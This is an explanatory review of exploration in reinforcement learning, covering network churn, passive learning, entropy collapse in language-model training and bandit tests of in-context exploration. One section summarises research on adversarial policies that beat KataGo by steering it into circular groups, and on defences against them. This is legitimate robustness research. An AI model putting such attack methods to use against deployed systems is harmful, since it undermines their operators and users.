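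One experiment tested whether churn provides exploration by training DoubleDQN with ε at 0.01 or zero. Actions were chosen either by the current network or by an older copy refreshed every 7,500 updates, which removes most of the churn from the agent's behaviour. With ε at zero and churn intact, the agent still learned well in many games. With less churn and ε at 0.01, it sometimes did worse. With less churn and ε at zero, its performance often collapsed.

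DoubleDQN normally starts with fully random play and reduces ε over the first 2% of training. Schaul and colleagues kept this phase in every version, including the one with ε = 0. R2D2 has no such phase, and its exploration appeared to suffer in about half of the games when ε was zero. Schaul and colleagues suggest that one reason is the missing phase and another is that R2D2 goes through only about 10,000 different networks in a run, compared with DoubleDQN's 10 million.

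The number of networks probably isn't the whole explanation. DoubleDQN kept most of the benefit of churn when its acting copy was refreshed about once every 1,000 updates, giving some 12,500 different networks in a run. R2D2 used a similar number, so the early forced exploration, or some other difference between the agents, probably matters too.

Churn gives limited support to untried actions because it mostly switches between actions with similar ratings. If a network rates the $5 bill at 5 and the $10 bill at 4.9, a small disturbance can reverse their order. If it rates the $10 bill at 0, reversing the order takes a disturbance 50 times as large. In this respect churn resembles softmax noise more than epsilon-greedy choice.

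Churn does better on the other tests. One can't tell from the current weights what the next update will change, and the agent learns from the results of the actions it takes. Churn may also be more representative than epsilon-greedy noise. An epsilon-greedy agent deviates for one step and usually undoes the deviation at the next, whereas an agent whose network has changed can follow a different course for several steps. Schaul and colleagues expect churn to produce this more consistent exploration, but their experiments did not measure it directly.

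### Churn late in training

In DoubleDQN, churn was about as high in the last quarter of training as in the first, while in R2D2 it fell. After an agent's score had levelled off, a single update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of situations. Much of this late churn occurs where the choice of action makes no difference, so it may not show that a capable agent keeps testing the actions it has neglected.

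Schaul and colleagues could check this in Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball, because they could calculate the true value of every action. Over 1,000 runs, churn late in training was concentrated in situations where all actions were equally good, such as when the ball was still high up. Changes became increasingly rare where the choice mattered.

A method that widens the gaps between an agent's ratings of actions also reduced churn. Agents using it still explored successfully with ε at zero, so DoubleDQN has more churn than it needs for exploration. But wide gaps make an agent less likely to switch actions even when its current preference is wrong. In the Atari game Freeway, one of three runs reached a high score, while the other two collapsed to zero and had much less churn. Three runs are too few to show whether low churn kept the agents stuck or resulted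 from their being stuck.

Churn also depends on continued learning. In preliminary tests of an actor–critic agent on a few Atari games, churn fell to zero along with the learning rate. An agent with fixed weights has no churn, so any protection churn provides during training stops when training ends.

### Learning from another agent's experience

If churn changes so many estimates without evidence, something has to correct the changes that make the agent worse. An earlier experiment, in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), shows how much of that correction comes from the agent acting on its changed estimates. Its design comes from a 1963 psychology experiment that coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

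Their version pairs two DoubleDQN agents with the same architecture but different starting weights. The active agent plays and learns as usual. The passive agent learns from the same records in the same order, but plays only when the researchers test it. This directly tests whether one agent's experience can replace another's, because the passive agent receives all the data from which the active agent successfully learns.

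Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately across 57 Atari games, and they reproduced the result with R2D2 and in several smaller environments. They show the performance gap in learning curves and give no overall figure for it. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. The agents' value estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took and less closely related for the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and the errors grew as training continued.

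A second design removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained one agent to a high standard, copied it, and then trained only the copy, using data generated by the fixed original. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance fell rapidly, even though its data came from the policy it had started with.

The copy's play also collapsed when the usual learning method was replaced with ordinary prediction of the total reward that followed each recorded action. This happened even though its predictions became accurate for the data it received. A freshly initialized network trained the same way also learned to predict these rewards, but it never played better than chance. Garrabrant's rigged market had the same combination of good predictions about the actions an agent takes and bad predictions about the actions it doesn't.

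The data contain little about those other actions. In a game with 18 actions, an agent with ε at 0.01 takes a non-greedy action on fewer than one step in 100. A store of its last million steps would therefore contain about 9,400 non-greedy steps, or roughly 560 for each action, spread over many different screens. The network has to extrapolate from these few cases, and if it wrongly ranks an action first, the agent takes that action.

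Several variations support this explanation:

- A higher ε in the active agent brought the passive agent's score closer to the active one's.
- Randomness in the environment did not help. In one version, the game sometimes ignored the agent's choice and repeated its previous action, which made outcomes more random but did not lead the agent to choose new actions.
- More training on the same records made the passive agent worse.
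- A larger store of records mostly delayed the failure.

The most effective change was to let the passive agent learn from its own play. When 10–20% of its training data came from its own actions (three to six of the 32 records in each update), the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. These records help because they show the results of the actions the agent currently prefers, including those it prefers by mistake.

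In the example with the bills, overestimates corrected themselves and only underestimates lasted, but this happens only if the agent acts on its estimates. A passive agent that rates a worthless bill at 20 never takes it during training, so it can keep an overestimate as easily as an underestimate. Acting greedily corrects overestimates and exploring corrects underestimates, but a passive agent does neither, and the records it learns from give feedback mostly about the other agent's choices.

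Schaul and colleagues later suggested that churn partly explains the collapse. They repeated the copied-agent design on five games and found that churn stayed high even when the data came from a fixed policy. Freezing all but the last layer reduced churn sharply, and the same restriction had largely protected the copies in the earlier study. On this account, churn changes the agent's preferences almost at random, and a passive agent accumulates mistakes that it would have discovered by acting.

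### Taking the lowest-rated action on purpose

Churn rarely leads an agent to take an action it rates very low, and epsilon-greedy choice selects such an action no more often than any other. In *Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2026), by contrast, with probability ε the agent takes the action it currently rates lowest, and otherwise it takes the one it rates highest.

The argument concerns the *temporal-difference error*, which compares the agent's estimate for an action with a new estimate based on what happened next:

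r + γ · max Q(next situation) − Q(action taken),

where r is the reward, γ is the weight given to later rewards, and the maximum is the highest rating in the next situation. Korkmaz proves that, averaged over random starting weights, this error is larger for the lowest-rated action than for a random one by more than

D − 2δ − η.

D is the distance between the lowest rating and the average rating. The terms η and δ limit how well informed the agent can be. The expected reward of the lowest-rated action must differ from that of a random action by less than η, and the agent's highest rating must change by less than δ on average from one situation to the next.

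Suppose four actions have ratings of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Their average is 0.3, so D is 0.2. If δ and η are both 0.05, the guaranteed advantage is 0.05. This advantage arises because the formula subtracts the agent's estimate for the action, and the lowest-rated action has the smallest estimate. A larger error in this sense doesn't prove that the agent learns more from the action, since an overrated action can produce an equally large negative error. The conditions also describe an agent near the start of training, when low ratings are mostly accidental. Later in training, a low rating is more likely to mean that the action is bad.

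Korkmaz tested the method on 26 Atari games, with five runs and only 100,000 steps of play. The median results for DoubleDQN below use a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1.

| Exploration method | Median score |
|---|---|
| Lowest-rated action with probability ε | 0.093 |
| Noisy networks (random noise inside the network) | 0.046 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.038 |

Korkmaz reports a 248% gain over epsilon-greedy, but that figure roughly matches the ratio of the two medians. The median was about 2.5 times as high, which is an increase of around 146%. The advantage was smaller among the games that went well, with 80th-percentile scores of 0.38 against 0.29 for epsilon-greedy. All the medians are less than a tenth of the human level, so the main result concerns the earliest stage of learning. Korkmaz also shows faster learning or better final policies in four games with full-length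 training.

With two bills, the method helps an agent that wrongly rates the $10 bill lowest, because the agent takes that bill on every exploratory round instead of half of them. In the earlier example with ε at 0.01, it would correct its mistake after about 700 rounds on average instead of 1,400.

Adding a third option can remove the benefit. Suppose the agent correctly rates the $5 bill at 5 and a worthless piece of paper at 0, but wrongly rates the $10 bill at 1. It takes the $5 bill on ordinary rounds and the paper on exploratory ones. If its estimates are entries in a table, it never takes the $10 bill and never corrects the error, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent eventually would. In each situation, the method concentrates its exploration on the lowest-rated action and does not try those rated between the lowest and the highest.

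Korkmaz notes that adding ordinary noise would restore the guarantee that the agent tries every action, but did not need it in the experiments because training was noisy enough. The method thus depends partly on shifts in the ratings like those Schaul and colleagues measured. It would also be a poor choice for a trained agent facing irreversible actions, because after training the lowest-rated action is often the one most likely to end the game.

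### Positions that a strong Go program rarely meets

A Go program can lack data about whole lines of play, not just about particular actions as in the Atari experiments. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

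The attackers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, but had no access to its weights. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win 97% of games against the program at 4,096 visits. The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by leading it to form a large circular group of stones and then capturing the whole group. For most of such a game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

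Self-play had therefore not covered these positions well enough, even though KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. We can't tell from the attack whether circular groups were absent from its training games or just too rare. Random variation in single moves would rarely produce them, because a particular sequence becomes less likely with each move it requires.

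More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but only to 82% when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% at 10 million, which takes over an hour per move even on powerful home computers. Search lets KataGo work out the consequences of moves it will not play, which amounts to calculating action counterfactuals. But KataGo evaluates the resulting positions with the same network, so the network's errors affect the calculation. Greater randomness in KataGo's play would probably not have prevented these losses either, because the adversary won even though its model of KataGo left out the search.

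From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way, and they later raised the proportion to a few tenths of a percent. Against a network trained this way, the original adversary won none of 50 games at 32 visits. Feedback therefore worked well once the program had some relevant experience. But after further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different circular group.

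In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence in later versions of KataGo, along with two others. For the first, they alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary against it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and trained it from scratch by self-play.

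| Defence | Result against an earlier adversary | Result against an adversary trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from attack positions, KataGo of May 2023 | Adversary won 0 of 50 games (32 visits) | Adversary won 47% (4,096 visits) |
| The same defence, KataGo of May 2024 | | Adversary won 56% (65,536 visits) |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | Adversary from the round before won under 5% (256 visits) | Last adversary won 42% (65,536 visits); a separately trained one won 81% (512 visits) but 4% (4,096 visits) |
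| Vision transformer | Original adversary won 2.5% (512 visits) | Adversary won 78% (65,536 visits) |

The defences made attacks harder, and some attacks failed against enough search, as the separately trained adversary's 4% win rate shows. But Tseng and colleagues always found an attack that worked, often using a small fraction of the compute needed to train the defended program. Most were variations on the circular group that people find easy to recognize. A new attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 visits against a network from December 2023.

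In terms of the four tests, adding attack positions provided support and feedback for the positions in the training set, but those positions did not represent what the next opponent would do. An adversary that trains against the finished program searches for weaknesses that the last round of training missed. The opponents in Garrabrant's examples also adapt to the agent's policy.

The vision transformer also failed, so KataGo's original network design is an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore and may settle into a local equilibrium. This resembles a self-confirming equilibrium in game theory, in which players can keep wrong beliefs about moves that nobody makes. The researchers suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents, but they did not test whether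 this would remove the weakness.

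## How reinforcement learning narrows a language model's choices

KataGo's developers could add missing positions to its training games by hand. A language model in reinforcement learning usually learns only from answers it has generated itself, so an answer it stops generating also disappears from its training data. Training changes how often the model generates each answer, and in many published runs its entropy falls steeply within the first few hundred steps, which researchers call *entropy collapse*.

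Most of these runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem, the training program draws a group of answers, often eight, and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

### Which way entropy moves with two bills

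Suppose a policy network takes the $10 bill with probability *p* and the $5 bill otherwise, so the rewards differ by D = 5. Averaged over both possible draws, a plain policy-gradient update with step size η raises the score of the $10 bill by ηp(1 − p)D and lowers the score of the $5 bill by the same amount, so the gap between the scores grows by 2ηp(1 − p)D.

The entropy of the choice is H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). If the gap grows by a small amount *g*, H changes by about −g · p(1 − p) · ln(p/(1 − p)). Substituting the growth of the gap for *g* gives

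change in H ≈ −2ηD · p²(1 − p)² · ln(p/(1 − p)).

The logarithm is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, so entropy falls if the agent is already more likely to take the better bill and rises if it is less likely to. With η at 0.1, one average update lowers the entropy of an agent that takes the $10 bill 80% of the time from 0.500 to 0.465. For an agent that takes it 20% of the time, the same update raises entropy from 0.500 to 0.535. The second agent's entropy keeps rising until the two bills are equally likely, then falls for the rest of training.

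Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the formula for any number of actions:

change in H ≈ −η · Cov(ln π, πA),

where π is an action's probability, A is its advantage, and the covariance is over the policy's own draws. *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out the derivation step by step, and with two actions the formula reduces to the one above. It assumes that training can adjust each score separately, which isn't true of a network with shared weights. Even so, when Cui and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, the measured fall in entropy closely followed the covariance.

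The covariance stayed positive throughout that run and was larger on easier problems. A pretrained model already tends to give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, so most rewards go to answers that were already likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which entropy rises because the rewarded answers are improbable.

### Why a rare action is hard to recover

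The average update also shrinks as the better action becomes rarer. With η at 0.1, an agent that starts with a 20% chance of taking the $10 needs about seven average updates to reach even odds. It needs about 110 if it starts at 1%, and about 1,000 if it starts at 0.1%.

Actual training depends on which answers the model happens to sample. If the model takes the $10 with probability 20%, a group of eight answers has an 83% chance of including at least one that takes it. That chance falls to 8% at a probability of 1%, and to 0.8% at 0.1%. If all eight answers take the $5, they all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO gives a lone success in a group a large advantage, which partly makes up for its rarity, but only when the success is sampled.

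*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which rewarding successes concentrates the policy, the concentrated policy finds fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even narrower set of answers. According to Verma, entropy collapse and the loss of variation in group rewards are two signs of the same failure. The run doesn't crash, so it can look healthy after the model has stopped improving.

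*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy also fell on prompts outside the training domain, though more slowly than on prompts inside it. Models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

### How fast entropy falls

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. On average, 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

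They found that a simple curve fits the relation between the score R on test problems and entropy:

R = −a · exp(H) + b.

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and its training data. With invented values of 0.2 for *a* and 0.7 for *b*, the score is 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 48% at 0.1, and 50% at zero entropy, which is the ceiling. For one model family, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted the final score with an error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

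Cui and colleagues describe the model as trading entropy for reward. But a fit along a training run shows only that the two change together, which would also happen if the model were becoming more certain of answers that it increasingly gets right. They also note that studies using other models, or data from another policy, found different patterns.

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2026) reports a faster collapse. Under GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model started with an entropy of about 0.25, lost much of it in the first 50 steps, and soon approached zero. The standard method makes eight updates from each batch of answers, so the later updates use slightly outdated data. Entropy fell in almost the same way with only one update per batch, so outdated data cannot be the main cause in this setting.

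In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Apple, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) agree that training on fresh data lowers entropy, but find that repeated updates usually lower it more. Xu and colleagues' main experiments gave the single-update methods a learning rate almost three times as high, which might explain part of the difference.

In Verma's first run with a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that looks up information before answering, average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two options, the probability of the less likely option would have fallen from about 4.7% to 1.3%.

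### Small losses over long trajectories

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that could make up to 75 rounds of searches, page visits and image inspections. They argue that a modest fall in entropy at each step can lead to a much larger loss of exploration over a whole trajectory, because an early choice determines which sources and hypotheses the agent can reach later.

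To illustrate the size of the effect with Verma's figures, suppose an agent makes 75 independent two-way decisions, and its chance of taking the less likely option at each falls from 4.7% to 1.3%. The chance that it takes the more likely option every time rises from about 3% to 37%. A plan that requires three particular unlikely choices becomes about 44 times rarer, although each choice becomes only 3.5 times rarer. Tai and colleagues tracked entropy per token, so their claim about whole trajectories is an inference from how such tasks branch.

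### Looser clipping

GRPO and PPO use *clipping* to limit how far a batch can move the probability of a token it contains. Clipping stops rewarding increases beyond 1.2 times the token's old probability and decreases below 0.8 times. The upper limit especially restricts rare tokens, since a token at 80% can rise to 96% in one batch, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

*Clip-Higher* raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one unchanged. A rare token whose probability rose by the maximum in every batch would then go from 1% to 10% in 10 batches instead of 13. Xu and colleagues found that most updates blocked at the upper limit would have raised entropy, and most blocked at the lower limit would have reduced it. This matches the result in the title of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

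The measured benefit of Clip-Higher varies. Petrenko and colleagues report that it kept entropy stable throughout training in their experiments. In Verma's search agent, it only delayed the entropy collapse, but the delay was long enough that the method would have appeared to work in a shorter test.

Cui and colleagues act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their *Clip-Cov* method leaves a small random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update. *KL-Cov* keeps such tokens in but penalizes large changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of a widely used training program, gives results for a model with 32 billion parameters:

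| Method | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Average over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 45.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 35.6% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 52.2% |

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain over GRPO was only 2 points.

In Verma's agent, Clip-Cov held entropy at around 0.73, though entropy drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750. Accuracy on two sets of questions rose by 5.6 and 8.4 points between steps 500 and 750, but each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains were two or three extra correct answers. On tests with 500 questions, the Clip-Cov version remained the best of its family, although two such evaluations gave different averages for it, 30.8% and 23.1%.

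### Objectives that preserve entropy

An entropy bonus is the most direct countermeasure, and in theory it guarantees every action a minimum probability. But Verma found no stable setting for it, because a small bonus did not stop the collapse and a large one made the agent's output incoherent. Verma attributes this to the bonus staying fixed while the pressure on entropy changes during training. Cui and colleagues also found simple entropy bonuses ineffective.

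Other methods adjust their settings during training. Xu and colleagues estimate whether the update for each token will raise or lower entropy. They give the updates expected to raise it a weight of 1 + λ and the others a weight of 1 − λ, choosing λ so that the estimated total increase and total decrease cancel. If the unweighted decrease is three times the increase, λ is 0.5. They report better average results than GRPO, Clip-Higher and the covariance methods on two models and six mathematics benchmarks, along with the steadiest entropy.

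Petrenko and colleagues change the advantages (a family of methods called REPO) or the clipping limits (ADAPO), with a controller that steers entropy towards a target. These methods almost closed the gap between training on reused data and training on fresh data. The resulting models also learned better when training continued in a new environment. In their experiments, a model's entropy over the whole run predicted its test accuracy better than its final entropy did. Runs that differed only in the last steps performed about equally well.

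In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) vary the clipping limits over time so that entropy rises and then falls, or oscillates within a shrinking range. They designed these schedules to end with low entropy because they consider a gradual decline necessary for accurate and stable output.

### Useful convergence and premature collapse

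Entropy alone does not show whether an agent has learned the right answer or become stuck. An agent that takes the $10 bill 99.9% of the time has the same entropy as one that takes the $5 bill 99.9% of the time. Verma found that some low-entropy runs were improving, and that accuracy was erratic in one run that kept its entropy without Clip-Cov.

Tai and colleagues therefore look at reward as well. Their training program flags a collapse when, for several checks in a row, average entropy has dropped by at least a set amount and average reward has barely changed. It ignores a fall in entropy while reward is still rising, but it would also flag an agent that had reached the best possible score, since that agent's reward would be flat too. To tell such an agent from a collapsed one, someone has to restore exploration and see whether the agent improves.

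Tai and colleagues did this by returning to the checkpoint from step 20, raising the entropy bonus and reducing the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run scored higher on validation questions than the original continuation. This suggests the first run had stopped improving too early. The evidence is limited because the resumed run lasted only five steps and the researchers changed two settings at once. Its final validation score of 42.3% also came from tests that allowed 75 rounds of tool use, and the score was 35.7% with 50 rounds.

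Another sign of premature collapse is the difference between pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that training raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 95% on one problem and lowers it from 5% to 0.1% on a second. Average pass@1 rises from 33% to 48%, but average pass@32 falls from 90% to 52%. The model has become more reliable on the first problem, which it could already solve, but has almost lost the ability to solve the second.

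### When smoothing prevents collapse and when it erases preferences

Training can also add too much exploration. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse*, analyse a model that trains on problems without known answers and earns reward when its answers agree with each other. This reward favours the answers the model already prefers. Hwang and Hwang add a smoothing term of strength *c* that pulls the policy towards giving all *n* possible answers the same probability.

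For a reward equal to the chance that another draw agrees, they prove three results:

- If *c* is below 1/n, the policy almost always concentrates on the answer that was likeliest at the start.
- If *c* is above n/(4(n − 1)), the policy becomes uniform from any start.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting policy.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.28. Their formulas give the following final probabilities for an answer that starts in the lead, if the other nine start equally likely.

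| Smoothing strength | Leader starts at 20% | Leader starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 10% |

Even the collapsed policy in the top row still draws each of the other answers about 0.5% of the time. The uniform policy draws every answer often but prefers none of them. A term that treats all answers alike cannot correct a wrong majority at any strength, because it never changes the order of the answers. Drawing the training answers at a higher temperature changes how fast the policy collapses but does not prevent the collapse.

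The boundaries depend on the reward. When Hwang and Hwang rewarded agreement with the majority in groups of 16, the two boundaries moved to 0.36 and 0.77. A reward from a reliable checker also changes the basic problem, because the average update then favours the better answer even if the model rarely gives it.

In a test on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the researchers used a bonus for rare answers instead of smoothing. The bonus prevented collapse and raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1. It kept more correct answers available but did not help the model choose among them.

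### What average token entropy hides

Most of these studies average entropy over all the tokens a model writes, although few of those tokens affect what it does. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", and at points where a model checks or corrects its work.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens and only one of them determines which bill it takes. If that token goes from even odds to certainty, the average entropy per token falls by 0.0007 nats, too little to notice in a training curve. Slightly more varied wording elsewhere could cancel the fall, so the run could still meet an entropy target.

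Average entropy can also fall while the model's choice between the bills stays open, because the model has settled on one way of phrasing its reasoning. Verma's drop in entropy from 0.188 to 0.070 fits either case, so we can't tell from it which searches the agent had stopped making.

A researcher has to measure a particular action to find out whether it keeps a usable probability, for example by drawing many complete responses to the same prompt and counting how often the action occurs. If the action has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the researcher needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

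### How much of the loss is a choice

If one action is better than all others and the objective is reward alone, the best policy takes that action every time. Petrenko and colleagues accept this, although they argue for preserving entropy during training. In such cases, continued training removes the alternatives because keeping them earns no reward. An agent that has correctly learned to prefer the $10 is no worse off without them until the payoffs change.

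When several actions are equally good, how much variety the model loses among them depends on the training method. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct approach 40% of the time and by another 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. A plain policy-gradient update changes each approach's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so the common approach's score rises four times as much as the rare one's, although both earn the same reward. By the time failures have dropped to 5%, the common approach is roughly 13 times as likely as the rare one, up from 4 times.

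Cui and colleagues also analyse the *natural policy gradient*, which changes each score in proportion to the advantage alone. Both methods' scores then rise equally, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1. The model can stop failing altogether and still use the rarer method 20% of the time.

Some of the loss is an unintended effect of the training software. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training programs round the logarithms of probabilities to a 16-bit format before computing the ratios used for clipping. The rounding makes the ratios slightly too large on average, so rewarded tokens reach the upper limit too early and penalized tokens reach the lower one too late. This has the opposite effect to Clip-Higher. With the numerical problems corrected and no explicit control of entropy, their agent completed 79% of the standard tasks and 71% of the harder ones in AppWorld, a test in which agents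 operate simulated apps, which they report as the best results to date.

Several methods that slow the fall in entropy also raise scores, so training for capability does not require entropy to drop to near zero in the first few hundred steps. Rewarding a model that is already right more often than not inherently narrows its choices somewhat, because each success makes a likely answer more likely. Developers can choose how fast this happens and how much variety remains. But the methods that improved scores in these experiments control clipping, a few influential tokens or an average over all tokens, and none guarantees a minimum probability for a particular neglected action.

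## Whether language models learn from their own random choices

Training narrows a model's choices, but it also lets the model learn from unusual ones. After release, a language model's weights usually stay fixed. If the model then takes the $10 bill by chance, the payoff appears only in its *context*, the text it reads before choosing its next words. The model can use that information for the rest of the conversation, but not afterward.

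Suppose a model takes the $10 bill 1% of the time when it has seen no results. In 1,000 separate conversations with one choice each, it takes the $10 about ten times, and it can't use the result of one conversation in another. In a single conversation with 1,000 choices, it first takes the $10 after about 100 rounds on average, provided the growing record of $5 choices doesn't lower the 1% chance. A model that learns from its context could then take the $10 in every remaining round.

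Developers can prolong the effect of a random choice by training a later version of the model on conversation logs. If they reward the choices that paid well, the later version takes the $10 more often, but if they train it to imitate the unaltered logs, it learns to take the $5 bill 99% of the time.

### Bandit tests of learning within a context

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. In the main problem, the model chose among five buttons for 100 rounds, with its earlier choices and payoffs in the prompt. The best button paid 1 with probability 60% and the others paid 1 with probability 40%. Otherwise, a press paid nothing. The researchers called a run a *suffix failure* if the model never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds.

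The table gives some of the GPT-4 results, with ten runs per setting. For comparison, it includes a greedy algorithm and UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to options it has tried less often.

| Player | Temperature | Runs with a suffix failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 1 | 40% |
| GPT-4, with a hint to explore, summarized results and written reasoning | 0 | 30% |
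| The same | 1 | 20% |
| The same, with an extra reminder to reason | 0 | 0% |
| Greedy algorithm | | 48% |
| UCB | | 2% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 prevented one failure in ten under each of two prompts, a difference that chance could easily produce. The only setting that worked well had a temperature of 0, so the model explored deliberately, without relying on random draws. In a longer test of 40 runs, this setting failed 3% of the time, compared with 12% when the prompt listed every past result instead of each button's average.

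The researchers also asked GPT-4 to assign each button a probability and drew the choice from those probabilities. This eliminated suffix failures, but GPT-4 kept pressing all the buttons about equally often, making little use of its plentiful experience with the best one.

### How training on bandits changes exploration

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on five-option bandits lasting 50 rounds. They trained some versions with reinforcement learning and others to imitate UCB's calculations. The trained models collected about as much reward as UCB and Thompson sampling, and they still did well in runs six times as long.

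However, the trained models stopped exploring too early more often than the untrained ones. Models rewarded for matching UCB's choices even outperformed UCB, because they learned a greedier variant that could drop an option after a few poor results.

Average payoff over a short run can favour this behaviour. In an invented example, a careful explorer loses 4 points in every 50-round run. A greedier agent loses nothing in nine runs out of ten but gets stuck in the tenth and loses 20 points, so it loses only 2 points on average. Over 500 rounds, the greedier agent loses 200 points when it gets stuck, and its average loss rises to 20, while the careful explorer's loss grows only slowly once it has found the best option. Training that rewards payoff over short runs can therefore raise a model's average payoff while making it more likely to keep a wrong belief permanently.

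### How current models explore

Misleading names alone can stop a model from trying the best option. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice among options with fixed payoffs of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each option once would have revealed the best. In the misleading version, the option labelled "Highest" paid 25 and the one labelled "Lowest" paid 75.

The researchers measured *regret*, the payoff a model misses by not taking the best option, on a scale from 0 (always the best) to 1 (always the worst). In the clothes recommendation task with the misleading ranks, OLMo-3.1-32B had a regret of 1.00, so it took the worst option in practically every round of all ten runs. Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.90. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's regret was much lower at 0.22, close to UCB's 0.15, but it rose to 0.56 when the misleading labels relied on general knowledge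 about clothes instead of stating a rank.

This is the learning version of the five-and-ten problem, where a label replaces the false estimate. Whatever randomness the models had did not lead OLMo to try the better option.

Austin and colleagues found that models explored much more when payoffs were negative. Subtracting 100 from every payoff does not change how the options rank, but a model that would stay with an option after receiving 25 is more likely to try another after receiving −75. Adding a warning that the labels might be misleading increased exploration slightly, and an instruction to explore increased it considerably.

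In a larger task, models can also run out of alternatives to try. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated a laboratory that tests protein variants. An agent could make 60 measurements among 160,000 candidates, only 7% of which worked at all. Each measurement was slightly noisy, so the agent had to decide whether to retest a promising variant or test a new one. They ran five models without tools, and each model's only memory was the record of its earlier orders and readings.

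On an artificial set of candidates, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75–94% of their measurements on candidates they had already ordered. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44% of its measurements on such repeats, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%. A simple scripted strategy used 24% on repeats and chose a better final candidate than any of the models. On real data for the protein GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements.

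The three models that repeated tests most still spent half or more of their measurements on repeats when every reading was exact, so noise does not fully explain the repetition. A running summary of results, which had mattered for GPT-4 with its five buttons, changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates helped much more. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 closed most of the gap to the scripted strategy on GB1. These models had trouble proposing new candidates that might work, and choosing at random among a model's own proposals cannot supply a candidate that it never proposes.

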